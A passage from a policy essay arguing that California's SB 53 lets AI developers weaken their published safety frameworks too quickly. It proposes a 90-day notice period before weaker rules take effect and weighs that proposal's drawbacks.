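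Developers can also change a promise when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the law required it to explain the change but not to delay it. A developer could even weaken a requirement, release a model the next day and publish the new text weeks later.

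A fixed notice period would close that gap. If a weaker rule took effect only 90 days after publication, a developer that discovered a problem the week before a launch would have to meet the old rule or delay the launch. Customers, employees and attorneys general would have three months to object. Stricter rules could take effect immediately, so that developers wouldn't have to wait to add a safeguard.

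Some changes would be hard to classify, such as replacing one test with another that is better at measuring cyberattack risk but worse at measuring biological risk. A developer might also discover that a promised test was useless and have to keep running it for three months. That seems tolerable, and a regulator could grant exceptions. The more serious problem is that some developers would make weaker promises from the start, knowing they couldn't quickly get out of them. A legal minimum for what each framework must promise would limit that, but lawmakers would then have to decide for themselves which tests and safeguards are good enough.
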